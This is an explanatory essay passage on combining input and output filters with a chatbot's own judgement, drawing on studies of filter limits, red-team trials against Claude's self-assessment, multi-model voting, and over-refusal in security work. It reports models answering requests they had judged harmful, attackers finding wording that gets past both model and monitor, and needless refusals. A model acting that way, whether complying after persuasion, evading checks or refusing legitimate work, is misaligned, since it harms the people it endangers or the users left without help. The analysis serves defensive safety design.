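Ball and colleagues conclude that intelligence cannot be separated from judgement, so safety has to come from inside the model. Their theorems show only that this is true of some possible models, not that it is true of Claude or ChatGPT. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million from a project on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum by exploiting a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

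That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop every attack. But the theorems give no error rate for ordinary abuse. Someone who asks in plain English for a grandmother's PIN has not hidden the request, and a filter that catches 90% of such requests is still useful. The theorems also do not show that a model's own judgement is reliable, since the models in the proofs produce the harmful output themselves. The main theorem does not rule out filters that are as powerful as the model, but a company would then have to make sure that the filter was safe.

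In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for a similar limit in practice. They applied several kinds of filter to a range of current models and let the filters examine more and more possible replies. The share of harmful replies fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter.

This is weak evidence about the filters that companies use. The study's filters and its test for harmful replies both relied largely on keywords and other simple rules. The rate could level off because a keyword filter keeps making the same mistakes however many replies it examines. A keyword test might also count a warning about phishing as harmful. With trained guard models, the rate might level off much lower, and the experiment can't show whether it would reach zero.

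### Can a model recognise its own harmful answer?

If filters have limits, a company might ask the main model to check its own answers, but a user who has persuaded the model to give a harmful answer may also have persuaded it that the answer is harmless. O'Shei calls this problem a circular dependency.

The CeSIA researchers asked models to answer a set of messages and, separately, to classify each message as harmful or harmless. The answers conflicted with the classifications on about 30% of the messages for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on more than half for Mistral Large and Grok-2. In some of these conflicts, the model refused a message it had classified as harmless, but in many it answered a request it had correctly classified as harmful.

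This counts against the idea that a capable model will use its judgement when it answers. But it also weakens the objection, because asking the same model a second question can catch some of its mistakes. The test was easier than a real self-check in one respect, since the models judged the message without first writing an answer that they would then have to reject.

The earlier trial of Anthropic's self-assessment is a closer test. Attackers succeeded in 19 of 24 tasks when nothing blocked them, and the silent assessment flagged 21 of the 24. If both figures describe the same attempts, Claude flagged at least 16 of the 19 successful attacks, so most of the arguments that persuaded Claude to help did not also mislead its assessment.

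When the assessment blocked messages, attackers still succeeded in 13 tasks, so they found wording that got past both Claude and its assessment. The objection therefore mostly holds for determined attackers who can keep trying, but largely not for a silent review. To block such attackers in real time, a company needs a check that isn't vulnerable to the same kind of wording.

One option is to have several models vote on each message. In a small trial by CeSIA researchers, a vote among GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.5 on 100 messages caught 94% of the harmful ones, compared with 90% for the best single model. With so few messages, the difference is only a handful of cases. The three models may also miss the same harmful messages, since their developers train them on much of the same public text.

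### The case for using both

Suppose that 1,000 harmful messages reach a chatbot. A filter misses 200 of them, and without the filter the main model would give harmful answers to 100 of the 1,000. If the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the model gives harmful answers to a tenth of the 200 missed messages, so only 20 harmful answers get through. If the filter misses all 100 of the messages that the model would answer harmfully, then 100 harmful answers get through, the same number as with no filter.

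Real systems fall somewhere in between. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* cites automated tests of Anthropic's first-generation classifiers, which checked both messages and replies. Adding them to a model reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%.

False alarms add up too. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages and the model needlessly refuses 2%, between 2% and 3% of harmless messages go unanswered. A company can limit false alarms by setting the filter's threshold high, so that it blocks only the clearest cases and leaves the rest to the model.

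A layer can also fail because it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in the unfiltered chats, and that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people deliberately testing the system. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

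The later check could not have taken back a dangerous answer, but it let Anthropic investigate whether the gap had done harm. The outcome is weaker evidence of what would happen if the filters were off for the public, although Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors.

Developers already combine more than two kinds of protection. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists five, including removing dangerous material from the training data, safety training, monitoring and limits on who gets access. Even if someone gets past a filter, the model may never have learned the dangerous details.

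### The best order for each kind of harm

Whether screening should come before or after reasoning depends on the potential harm, because the formula from the section on flagged messages, F / (F + B), gives very different thresholds for different harms. If a correct block prevents twice as much harm as a false alarm causes, a company should block a message when the chance of harm is above 33%. If it prevents 100,000 times as much, the threshold falls to 0.001%.

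| Kind of message | Cost of delay | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at the chatbot | Small | Almost none | A customer can't complain | The model replies, with no filter in front |
| Sign of distress | Small in text, larger in speech | Possibly a death | Small for a helpline, large for a refusal | A detector runs alongside the model but never blocks |
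| Request for help with a mass-casualty weapon | Small | Possibly many deaths | A researcher loses an answer | A filter checks first, the model can refuse, and a filter checks the reply |
| Security question with good and bad uses | Large during an attack | Varies widely | Large, because most users are honest | The model reasons first, and a review follows |
| Spoken abuse or threat | Large | Depends on whether it reaches anyone | Falls unevenly on different speakers | Checks run alongside the model, with a pause before it acts |

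The model should read an insult such as "You are worthless" before any screening, because blocking it protects nobody if only the machine receives it. The model can also tell an insult from a quotation more often than a toxicity classifier can. If the abuse continues, the model can stop replying. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations* reports that a user whose conversation Claude has ended can start a new one at once or edit an earlier message and try again, so ending one by mistake does little harm. But if the chatbot is going to post the insult or send it to someone, the company should screen the outgoing text before anyone else receives it.

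A distress detector should have a low threshold and pass its estimate to the main model without stopping the message, because a needless helpline number does little harm and a refusal can do a lot. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes tests on subjects such as self-harm that include ambiguous situations and long conversations, both of which a single-message filter handles badly. A second or two of reasoning does no harm in a text chat if it improves the reply.

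Requests about weapons that could kill thousands of people justify several layers of screening and many false alarms, because a single miss could do so much harm. The same approach would work badly for computer security, where most of the people asking are defenders and blocking their questions can help attackers. Bianco argues in *The safety penalty* (2026) that increasingly restrictive models hold up security teams while they are responding to an attack, and that the attackers do not face the same restrictions.

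The best models already refuse most clearly harmful security requests. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results for 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks. The leading downloadable model broke the rules in 44% of cases, while the two best closed models did so in under 1%. Closed models often come with their developers' own filters, so the low figures may not be due to the models alone. A company that builds its chatbot on a downloadable model has more reason to screen messages before they reach the model. The paper also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, which matters because a model could reach a 0% rule-breaking rate by refusing everything.

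Delay matters most in speech, so a slow filter that must finish before the model starts is a poor choice for a voice assistant. If the assistant writes its reply as text before speaking, the software can check each sentence while the assistant speaks the previous one. A sentence of 15 words takes about six seconds to say but may take the model only half a second to write, so the user waits only for the first check. Each check must finish before its sentence begins, because the assistant can't take back what the user has already heard.

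Shouting at the assistant calls for the same treatment as a typed insult, and an angry tone alone is too unreliable a sign to justify blocking anything. But the assistant can hold a message meant for another person until it has been checked. If a user says in a menacing voice, "Tell Sam I'll be waiting outside when he finishes work," the assistant can reply to the user at once while a slower check examines the words, the tone and the earlier conversation. If the result is unclear, the assistant can ask what the user wants Sam to know. If the user was offering Sam a lift, the check delays the offer by a few seconds.
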